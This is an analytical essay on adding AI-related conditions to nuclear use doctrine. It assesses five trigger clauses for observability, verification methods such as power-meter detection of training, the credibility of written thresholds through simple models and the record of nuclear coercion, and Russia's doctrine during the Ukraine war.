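Even an inspector with full access would lack an agreed test for how dangerous a model is. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet determine how dangerous a model is from its internal workings by a method all experts would accept.

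Hendrycks, quoted by MIRI, has suggested that a clearer trigger would be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months and to be noticeable from outside. MIRI replies that it might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state that waited for full automation would be reacting at the last possible moment. The trigger is also less clear than it seems, since AI already does part of the research and its share can grow gradually.

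*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of MAIM, restates the argument that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. That prediction may be accurate. But if the trigger is what the threatened state perceives, the rival cannot know in advance how far it may take its AI project, even if the clause is published.

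### An amount of computing power

The computing clause is the clearest of the five, because a developer can count the operations in a training run and stop before reaching the limit. Choosing the limit is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set an absolute limit on training. One set it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest.

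Any limit on computing power would soon be out of date, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. A rival could eventually build the feared system while staying below the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations does not show whether that number is related to the danger.

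The declaring state could at least look for the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Centres of that size need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every site in its sample above that threshold and missed all four below it.

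An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run at the proposed limit of 10^27 operations would therefore occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months, and a state would probably notice a site that large. A run at the strictest proposed limit, 10^24, would take 1,000 chips about a month in a building that satellites could easily miss, so that limit would be the hardest to monitor.

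A rival that hid its chips would be even harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the sites of only 15%. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a state might also power a secret site with a military reactor. It estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

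### What verification research could and could not observe

Researchers are working on better ways to monitor AI development, mostly for use under a treaty. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
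- national intelligence.

They believe states could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but a determined state could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until the technology improves a great deal. A state that issued a threat on its own would have to rely mainly on its intelligence services, because the rival would have no reason to let in the threatening state's equipment or interviewers.

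*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage could give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular if a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, because it cannot then use a threat based on that line to obtain them. A nuclear clause would have the same problem.

Power meters are among the more promising tools for detecting AI training. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

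Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. An operator who drastically varied the work in each cycle could conceal the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, however, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding training this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get the same result.

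The power data in the study were simulated, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm. The verifier must also already know about the site and have a meter there that the operator cannot tamper with. Even then, the verifier would learn from the meter only that someone is training a model, not what the model can do.

Other methods have similar gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data entering and leaving a known AI cluster, but explicitly leaves undeclared computing power to others. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check a ban on AI research, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations, and warns that some are not ready for use. He cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100s, an amount he calls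 "effectively undetectable", to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Researchers often need larger experiments to show that an idea works at scale, and these would be easier to notice.

States may also hesitate to use the inspection powers they have. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and none has ever done so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls research on AI verification "nascent" and allows methods to be changed in case new developments make them useless.

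### How often an alarm would be true

Even a good detection system would produce mostly false alarms if the event it looked for were rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that the rival has crossed the line. The declaring state's intelligence system detects 90% of real crossings and raises an alarm in 5% of cases where the rival has not crossed it. About 73% of its alarms would then be false.

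In 1,000 such situations, the rival has crossed the line in 20, and the system detects 18 of them. In the other 980, it raises 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are true, so an alarm has about a 27% chance of being right.

The assumption of 90% detection is probably generous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits the International Atomic Energy Agency with about the same detection rate for covert attempts to build nuclear weapons, and the agency can send inspectors to take physical samples.

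Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few crossings. Even if the state detected every crossing, an alarm would have only a 29% chance of being true. To raise that to 90% without improving detection, the state would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%. It could also wait for a second alarm, which would raise the chance to about 87% if it came from an independent system of the same quality. But two agencies that rely on the same defector or the same satellite images are not independent, so agreement between them would raise the chance by much less.

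Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the state checked once a month and each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the rival had done nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who initially saw a 20% chance that the rival had crossed the line would raise that to 82% after the same alarm. No one has a record of past crossings from which to calculate a starting estimate for AI, so officials would have to use their judgement, and fear of the rival would tend to push the estimate up.

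A power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues simulated would be much more reliable. With an 87% detection rate, a 0.1% false-alarm rate and the same 2% starting estimate, its alarms would be right about 95% of the time. But they would only indicate training, which is legal and common, so the state would still have to work out whether the training was dangerous.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how both kinds of error might happen. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. More spying might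 reduce these errors, but the article warns that the rival could see it as an attempt to steal the technology and respond with more secrecy and disinformation.

### Small steps and ordinary commerce

A rival can also approach a line in steps that are each too small to justify a response, which MIRI calls "salami slicing". Under the capability clause, each new model would do slightly more of a researcher's work than the last. Under the computing clause, a company could train several specialised models just below the limit and use them together. A navy could improve its submarine tracking one sensor or software update at a time.

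The declaring state would face the same choice after each step, and a nuclear threat would be out of proportion to any single step. If it did not respond to several steps, the rival might reasonably conclude that the published line was not the real one.

Drafters could set the trigger at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI favours this for a deterrence regime and suggests limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating computing power in data centres. Breaches of these limits are easier to observe than capabilities, and they leave more time to respond. MIRI accepts that such limits would delay some of the benefits of AI.

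However, an early line also covers much ordinary business. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. The number is probably higher now, and many of these sites store files or run websites. Limits on training would raise similar problems. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 would therefore treat a product that millions of people have used as grounds for a nuclear threat.

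MIRI's proposal would restrain both sides, whereas a state declaring a unilateral clause would ask its rival to give up a leading industry but would keep its own. The rival would be unlikely to comply, and other countries with large data centres might wonder whether the clause applied to them.

### A deployed counterforce system

The counterforce clause names the danger more directly, and parts of such a system would be visible. A state can count satellites and interceptors in orbit, and may be able to find sonar arrays on the seabed. But the AI that makes the sensors dangerous is software, and a navy could install a better tracking program overnight without visibly changing its ships or sensors.

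Neither side could easily tell whether the system was good enough to meet the declared condition. The rival would have its software's estimates of where the declaring state's submarines were, but might not know whether those estimates were correct. The declaring state would know where its submarines had been, but not what the estimates were. A third party would need both sets of secrets to measure the system's accuracy. It would also need an agreed meaning for "most of the state's nuclear forces", and nuclear states do not usually publish how many of their launchers could survive an attack.

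To stay below the declared threshold, a rival would have to guess how the declaring state would judge its sensors. The rival may also need those sensors to protect its own ships from attack submarines.

The drafters could make the clause more precise by naming physical objects, such as more than 1,000 interceptors in orbit or a permanent sonar network in a particular sea. Such a clause would pass the tests much more easily, but it would no longer refer to AI. It would also not cover an improvement made entirely in software, the case Winter-Levy considers most dangerous.

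### An attack on NC3

A rival can comply with the clause on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by not attacking those systems, without having to disclose or dismantle any technology. A missile strike on an early-warning radar would leave damage that other governments could confirm from satellite images.

Outsiders still disagree about what belongs to NC3. The American network has more than 150 systems by Lalwani's count and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute. Some equipment also serves conventional forces, so a rival fighting a conventional war might destroy part of the nuclear system without intending to. The declaring state could publish a list of protected sites, but that would also tell an attacker which sites mattered most.

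Cyberattacks are harder to judge. When a communications link fails, engineers have to find out whether a fault or an intruder caused it and, if it was an intruder, who they were and what they wanted. The state might not be able to show its evidence to a third party without revealing how it monitors its networks. It might also miss the attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

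AI agents could also cross this line without an order from their government. A clause could reduce this risk by applying only after serious disruption, or by giving the rival a short time to stop the attack and explain it. Both changes would make the threshold safer, but they would also delay a response, which would be dangerous if a disarming strike had begun.

### An observed loss of retaliatory capacity

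The last clause names the harm itself, so a rival could not evade it by using a different weapon, and the two sides would not have to argue about how advanced the rival's AI is. But it depends on a level of security that nuclear states have always struggled to define. *Lessons from US–Soviet Strategic Nuclear Arms Control* (Lebovic, 2016) describes how the United States had trouble setting standards against the Soviet threat throughout the Cold War because it was hard to know when the requirements of deterrence had been met.

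The rival would know even less, because it could not tell how many of the declaring state's launchers it could threaten before that state decided it could no longer retaliate. Publishing that number would reveal how much damage the declaring state could absorb. Independent inspectors would need access to some of the state's most closely guarded information, including where its submarines were and whether launch orders could reach them.

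A state might also lose its deterrent without noticing in time. If a rival learned to track all of the state's submarines, they would patrol as usual and the government could go on believing they were hidden. If the rival destroyed them, the government would find out too late. A partial loss would be easier to act on, but the state would have to announce that its deterrent was failing when it most needed the rival to believe in it.

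### The five clauses compared

| Trigger | Rival knows what is forbidden | Declaring state can tell | Third party could check | Rival can stop short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | No; experts disagree about AGI | Rarely | No | Hardly; developers cannot predict capabilities |
| Computing power | Yes | Large sites, mostly; small or hidden ones, no | Only with access to the sites | Yes, at a high commercial cost |
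| Counterforce system | Partly | Large hardware, mostly; software, no | Partly | Partly |
| Attack on NC3 | Mostly | Physical attacks, yes; intrusions, sometimes | Physical attacks, yes; cyberattacks, slowly | Yes, except by accident |
| Lost retaliation | No; the level is secret | Partly, and late | No | Only by guessing |

The NC3 clause works best as a trigger that both sides can recognise, and it does not need to mention AI. Russia's condition 19(c) already includes a similar trigger, as did the American review of 2018. The computing clause is second best, but its threshold is a poor measure of the danger to nuclear forces, and a rival with better algorithms could reach the same capability without crossing it.

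A state that wanted to mention AI in its declared conditions could still say that a rival's AI capability would make it take an attack more seriously, as in the earlier example of a strike on a Russian radar. It would then not have to threaten nuclear use on uncertain evidence about AI alone.

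## How much credibility a written threshold adds

A rival may understand a threshold perfectly and still doubt that anyone would enforce it. If Russia used nuclear weapons because the United States had built a powerful AI system, the United States could devastate Russia in return. Most leaders would probably rather live with a rival's lead in AI, however dangerous, than suffer such retaliation. The rival can make the same comparison, so it has good reason to doubt the threat.

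A declaration does not weaken the retaliation that would follow nuclear use. It could add credibility only by making it more damaging for the leader to back down, or by convincing the rival that the leader fears its AI more than the rival had thought.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat more believable. Leaders tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they will suffer later if they back down. For example, voters might punish a president who drew a red line and then failed to enforce it. Leaders sink costs by spending money now, such as on mobilising troops. The expense suggests that they care about the issue, but it gives them no extra reason to fight later.

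A government can add a paragraph to its doctrine for almost nothing, so an AI clause would mainly tie hands, by making it harder to back down later. The government could also sink costs, perhaps by keeping more missile submarines at sea. There is some evidence that politicians notice both kinds of signal. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged another side's resolve.

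In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, because a leader who planned to back down would not accept the loss that comes with it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also creates a greater risk of war. The result about bluffing holds only if the losses are real. A government could easily bluff with a written clause if it would lose little by publishing the clause and then ignoring it.

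The wording therefore matters a great deal, because a leader who only "reserves the right" to respond with nuclear weapons can do nothing without breaking a promise. Russia's 2024 doctrine uses this weaker form. Karaganov's proposed obligation to use nuclear weapons would replace it with a promise to respond.

Scholars disagree about whether vague threats bind leaders. Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that even a vague nuclear threat creates a "commitment trap", because the public will punish a leader who does not follow through. But *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites later survey experiments in which American respondents punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones.

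### A simple model of the threat

Suppose the rival has crossed the threshold and the declaring state must decide whether to carry out its threat. Three costs matter:

- E, the cost of enduring the rival's AI;
- A, the penalty for backing down after making the threat;
- R, the cost of acting, including the rival's retaliation.

The state acts if E + A is greater than R. Without a declaration, A is zero.

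The rival does not know how much the state fears its AI. Suppose it thinks that E is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, and that R is 100, in arbitrary units. Without a declaration, the state acts only if E is above 100, which has a chance of 10/110, or about 9%. If the declaration creates a penalty of 10, the state acts whenever E is above 90, and the chance rises to 20/110, or about 18%.

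The rival stops only if that chance, multiplied by what it would lose, exceeds what it would gain by continuing. Suppose it would lose 100 and gain 15. Without the declaration, its expected loss is about 9, so it continues. With the declaration and a penalty of 10, its expected loss is about 18, so it stops.

| Penalty for backing down (A) | Chance that the state acts | Rival's expected loss | Does a rival that would gain 15 stop? | Does a rival that would gain 50 stop? |
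|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9 | No | No |
| 5 | 14% | 14 | No | No |
| 10 | 18% | 18 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 36% | 36 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 55% | 55 | Yes | Yes |

The rival with 15 to gain stops once the penalty exceeds 6.5, while the rival with 50 to gain stops only once it exceeds 45. Advanced AI could bring economic growth, scientific discoveries and military power, so its owner would probably value it at closer to 50 than to 15.

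These numbers favor the clause because they include cases in which enduring the rival's AI is worse than nuclear retaliation. If R were 200 and nothing else changed, the state would never act unless the penalty exceeded 90. A full nuclear exchange with the United States might well do a country many times more harm than falling behind in AI.

However, the declaring state could act without starting a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can take steps that make an unwanted war more likely, such as putting its forces on alert, and that the rival may give way to avoid the risk. If an alert carried a 10% risk of a war whose harm to the declaring state was 1,000, R would be 100 again. That would make the threat more believable, but also less frightening, because the rival too would face only a 10% risk of war.

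A declaration might also change what the rival believes about E. If the rival decided that only a government with an E above 55 would publish an AI clause, it would put the chance of action at 10/55, or 18%, even without a penalty. But a much less worried government could publish the same clause just as easily, so the rival might learn little from it.

### Why the penalty may be small

Theorists often argue that elected leaders can make more credible threats than autocrats, because voters and opposition parties can punish them for backing down. A leader who controls the main media and faces no serious electoral challenger has less to fear from backing down. Even voters who are free to punish their government might be relieved that it had decided against a nuclear war.

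A capability clause would also give the leader easy excuses for not carrying out the threat. The government could say that the rival's system was less dangerous than first reports had suggested, or that its own experts were still studying it. A rival's AI can improve for years without forcing the kind of decision that an invasion forces within days, so the government might never have to admit that it had backed down.

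Other audiences could still penalize a president who ignored a published threshold. Generals and security officials might lose confidence in the president, and foreign governments might begin to doubt the doctrine's other conditions, including those meant to deter invasion. The extent of that doubt would depend partly on how the state behaved when rivals approached its earlier thresholds, as Russia's rivals have done since 2022.

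The rival has to estimate this penalty from outside. If it thinks the penalty is 2 when it is really 30, it may continue and then face a state that feels compelled to act. A binding commitment therefore increases the danger without improving deterrence if the rival does not notice it.

### Stopping a programme already under way

American and Chinese companies are already trying to build AGI, so a clause requiring either country to stop would be compellence. A clause forbidding attacks on NC3 would be deterrence, because either country could comply by continuing not to attack.

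Compellence is generally harder than deterrence. When a state refrains from attacking, nobody can be sure that it ever intended to attack, so it can comply without embarrassment. A state that closed its leading AI laboratories after a nuclear threat would visibly have given in. It would also lose its investment and might expect further demands. In the model, these consequences raise the gain from continuing, which in turn raises the penalty that the declaring state needs.

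The line between deterrence and compellence is not always sharp. If a state declared a threshold against AI-enabled submarine tracking before anyone had built such a system, it would be trying to deter. Once a rival had the system in service, the same declaration would be an attempt to compel the rival to give it up. This is a reason to declare early, but at that stage neither side may know which technology will matter.

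### The record of nuclear coercion

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They give their evidence at greater length in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They use a data set of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, at least one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. The data set excludes demands between states already at war.

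Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 10 cases, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a book review from the Arms Control Association. That is a success rate of 20%, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding 16% of the time.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that coercers usually want something nuclear weapons cannot seize, such as a city or hostages. A nuclear attack would also bring sanctions and isolation, and because a coercer's survival is rarely at stake, few demands are worth those consequences. Britain's nuclear weapons did not persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and China's did not persuade Vietnam to leave Cambodia in 1979. A state that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent could more plausibly say that its survival was at stake, so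 its threat might be more credible than most of those in the data set.

Most of these states had nuclear weapons but did not threaten to use them, so the figures measure how much possession helped in a dispute. They are only indirect evidence about explicit nuclear threats.

Critics also object that success rates can hide differences in bargaining power. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time. The strong states still win three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after they account for selection effects of this general kind. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* on the book, Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, a selection effect that may distort comparisons with other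 states.

Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. They add that such databases count military victories as successes, even when the threat that came before them failed. In 1991, for example, Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and a US-led coalition then drove its army out.

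Downes and Glaser (2026) give the main reply to both sides in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they count only nuclear threats, whether explicit or tacit. They find ten since 1945, in nine cases, and judge that about 30% succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which both superpowers achieved something. With only ten threats, judging one differently would change the success rate by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the Soviet threat to China worked but call the victory "feeble".

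Downes and Glaser's explanation is that states choose which crises to enter. A government that expects a nuclear threat and carries on anyway has probably decided the issue is worth the risk. The two sides in a crisis are therefore fairly evenly matched in resolve and strength, and the outcome depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis. A larger arsenal helps mainly when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, because the target has not taken it into account.

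Publishing an AI clause would give up the advantage of surprise, because the rival could read it years in advance. A rival that continued anyway would probably be one that the threat did not frighten. But a cautious rival might quietly drop a project before any crisis began, and no data set of threats and crises would record that the clause had worked.

Downes and Glaser also list the conditions that make a nuclear compellent threat more likely: the coercer has large interests at stake, larger than the target's; it cannot get what it wants with conventional forces; it has a nuclear advantage; and the norm against nuclear use does not restrain it. A state falling behind in AI would probably have large interests at stake and too little conventional strength. It would have no useful nuclear advantage against the United States or Russia if Downes and Glaser are right that a larger arsenal does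 not matter when both sides have large, survivable forces. The leader in AI might also care as much about keeping its lead as the other state did about ending it.

### The experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a more extreme way of tying hands, in which a computer launches the weapons automatically. A leader who has only made a public threat must still choose whether to carry it out. Automation removes that choice, so the comparison between E + A and R in the model above no longer matters.

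The researchers asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous public warning in which President Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read his explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions of the threat, people kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. The researchers told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

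Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

- 800 members of the public in September 2023, each of whom read one of the explicit threats;
- about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, with wording that put less stress on the computer having the final say;
- 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, each of whom read both explicit threats in random order.

Explicit threats worked better than the ambiguous warning. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. The difference was much smaller among the MPs, whose average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the ambiguous warning and 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control.

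Automating the threat had a further effect, but the results varied. In the first study, automation raised the public's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and the share who strongly opposed defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second study also found automated threats more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was smaller and not statistically significant. The MPs found the automated threat no more credible, at 39.1%, yet were about 9 points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

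In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". Explicit threats also had a downside in the first study, because they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and favour higher defence spending. The public, but not the MPs, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

The experiment's respondents read about a specific threat made during a war and backed by a confirmed military order, and NATO could comply by keeping its missiles and aircraft out of the fight. A clause about AI in a peacetime doctrine would have none of these advantages. The respondents were also answering a survey, while ministers in a real crisis would have advisers, allies and their own intelligence.

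The comparison between ambiguous and explicit threats is more relevant to a doctrine than the results on automation. A clause that "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons would fall between the two, because it mentions the weapons but doesn't commit the state to using them. Even the explicit threat raised the MPs' estimate by only about 4 points. In the illustrative model, that rise corresponds to a penalty of about 4, which is too small to stop even the rival that would gain only 15.

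### Whether a state would run the risk

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack on data centres or a cyberattack might not end the programme. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

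Yet they also think a state might run a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves at great speed. In the model, such evidence would raise E. If the rival came to believe that E was between 50 and 160, it would put the chance of action at 55% without any declaration. A penalty of 10 would raise this to 64%, but the threat would already be frightening without it. A written clause would make the most difference when the rival was unsure how worried the other state was, and much less once the danger was obvious.

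Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a formal argument that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails in a race to AGI. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy it first. Deployment costs I, a working AGI is worth V, and the system works as intended with probability π. If it does not, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize, and each state compares two payoffs:

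- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines because a state that waits suffers it anyway. It therefore cancels out, and a state deploys once V exceeds I/π. If I is 10 and π is 50%, that threshold is 20 whether the harm from the catastrophe is 100 or 1,000, so a larger catastrophe does not slow the race.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back survives, and Tan sets its payoff for waiting at zero. If π is the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's arsenal, the threshold for attacking is (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers as before, the threshold rises from 120 to 1,020 when the loss from catastrophe, D, rises from 100 to 1,000, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive.

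Tan's argument concerns the fear of a shared AI accident, and the model does not include a state that threatens nuclear use over AI. Such a threat would add a possible loss that the leader could avoid by waiting, so that loss would not cancel out. If deployment brought an 18% chance of a nuclear strike, with a loss to the leader of 500, the threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 200. Tan proposes a financial penalty that works similarly, because only the side that deployed an unsafe system would pay it.

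The credibility of this nuclear threat depends on the model's other assumptions. Tan assumes the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not strike back. In that case, the lagging state would have to carry out its threat before deployment, relying on uncertain evidence about the rival's progress. If large arsenals remain survivable, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, the state could wait for clearer evidence, but it would also have less reason to make the threat.

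The assumption that the winner takes everything is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. In Tan's equations, if the second state to reach AGI still got a quarter of the value, the threshold for deployment would rise from 20 to 40. If the two states shared the value equally, neither would have any reason to rush.

Tan also assumes that both states are equally likely to build AGI safely. Suppose instead that the lagging state has a 40% chance and its rival 60%, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100. The lagging state's threshold for deploying would then be 75, up from 25 if both had a 40% chance, because rushing would make a disaster more likely. That state might then prefer to stop its rival by other means, including threats.

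Finally, the model assumes that the rival will keep racing. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race, when both sides can still choose restraint. They find that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A nuclear clause would have its best chance then, before the rival had invested heavily. Tan expects that, late in the race, a state that sees its rival about to win will rush out its own unsafe system. A lagging state with a capable AI programme might prefer that to a nuclear threat.

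### What naming AI adds to existing clauses

An AI clause would have to add something to the threats nuclear states already make. Russia's current doctrine covers several of the situations such a clause might address.

| What the rival does | Existing Russian condition | What naming AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Disables NC3 with an AI-enabled cyberattack | 19(c), which does not limit the means of attack | Confirmation that cyberattacks count |
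| Invades with AI-equipped conventional forces | 19(d), if the threat to sovereignty or territory is critical | Almost nothing |
| Attacks one early-warning radar while fielding AI-enabled counterforce | Possibly 19(c) | A warning that Russia would take the attack more seriously |
| Uses its lead in AI for political or economic pressure | None, because 19(d) requires conventional aggression | A new threat with a vague trigger |
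| Builds or deploys the AI system | None | A new threat that would be hard to believe |

The threat to respond to an attack on NC3 is already fairly credible, because a state that believed a disarming strike had begun would expect to suffer a nuclear war even if it held back. Suppose the rival thinks E in this case is between 60 and 160, and R is still 100. The chance of a nuclear response is then 60% without any penalty for backing down and 70% with a penalty of 10. Either figure would deter most rivals, and the existing condition may already create the penalty.

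A threat over the AI system itself would give the drafters the most new coverage, but it starts out much less credible than their other threats. In the earlier example, the declaration doubled the chance of action, but only from 9% to 18%, and only because the leader would have faced real consequences for backing down.

The phrase about sovereignty in 19(d) applies only when there is conventional aggression. A Russian official could claim that dependence on American AI, or defeat in an economic contest, threatened the country's sovereignty, but that alone would not meet the condition. Dropping the requirement of conventional aggression would make the condition so broad that a rival could not tell ordinary competition from a cause of nuclear war.

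The combined trigger is the most useful addition, though its effect would be on how a rival fights. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that a state using conventional force against a nuclear power must win while staying below its opponent's threshold, which often makes winning harder. An opponent that threatens early nuclear use leaves even less room for such operations. If Russia issued the warning about its radars, NATO planners might avoid attacking them, but NATO would not have to close a laboratory or give up any of its AI.

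## What happened when Russia's declared thresholds were approached

The war in Ukraine is the closest available test of whether rewriting a nuclear threshold changes anyone's behaviour. Between August 2024 and November 2026, Ukraine occupied part of Russia, fired American missiles into it, destroyed nuclear-capable bombers and launched more than a thousand drones at it in one night. Russia rewrote its conditions for nuclear use early in this period but did not use a nuclear weapon.

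### Kursk, August 2024

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Within a week their commander claimed to control about 1,000 square kilometres. No foreign army had seized so much Russian territory since the Second World War.

The 2020 doctrine was still in force, and its condition on conventional aggression, 19(d), required a threat to the state's existence. The loss of a border district was far from such a threat. Moscow would have had an easier case under the 2024 wording, because an occupation affects territorial integrity, but it would still have had to call the threat "critical".

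President Putin called the Kursk incursion a provocation, and the security services declared a counter-terrorism operation in three border regions. Russia then fought a conventional campaign, with help from North Korean troops, and recovered most of the territory by the spring of 2025. President Zelensky said the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled, and he cited the incursion in again asking for permission to fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. Washington accepted the use of some American weapons in Kursk but kept its ban on deeper strikes.

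### The preview, the decree and the missiles

On 12 September 2024 Putin said that lifting the ban would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia, and on 25 September he previewed the new doctrine. In mid-November the press reported that President Biden had lifted the ban. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) reports that the decree followed within days. As it came out, Ukraine fired ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, at a target in the Bryansk region.

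The strike met the literal wording of condition 19(a), on ballistic missile launches, which sets no minimum for their number, range or warhead. The drafters presumably had a strategic attack in mind, and the most prominent Russian responses relied on other passages. According to the Belfer Center, when the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was asked whether such a strike could bring a nuclear response, he said yes and pointed to the new wording on sovereignty and territorial integrity. The military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok thought the joint-attack rule in paragraph 11 "fully applies". Dmitry Medvedev claimed a right to strike Kyiv and the main NATO facilities with weapons of mass destruction.

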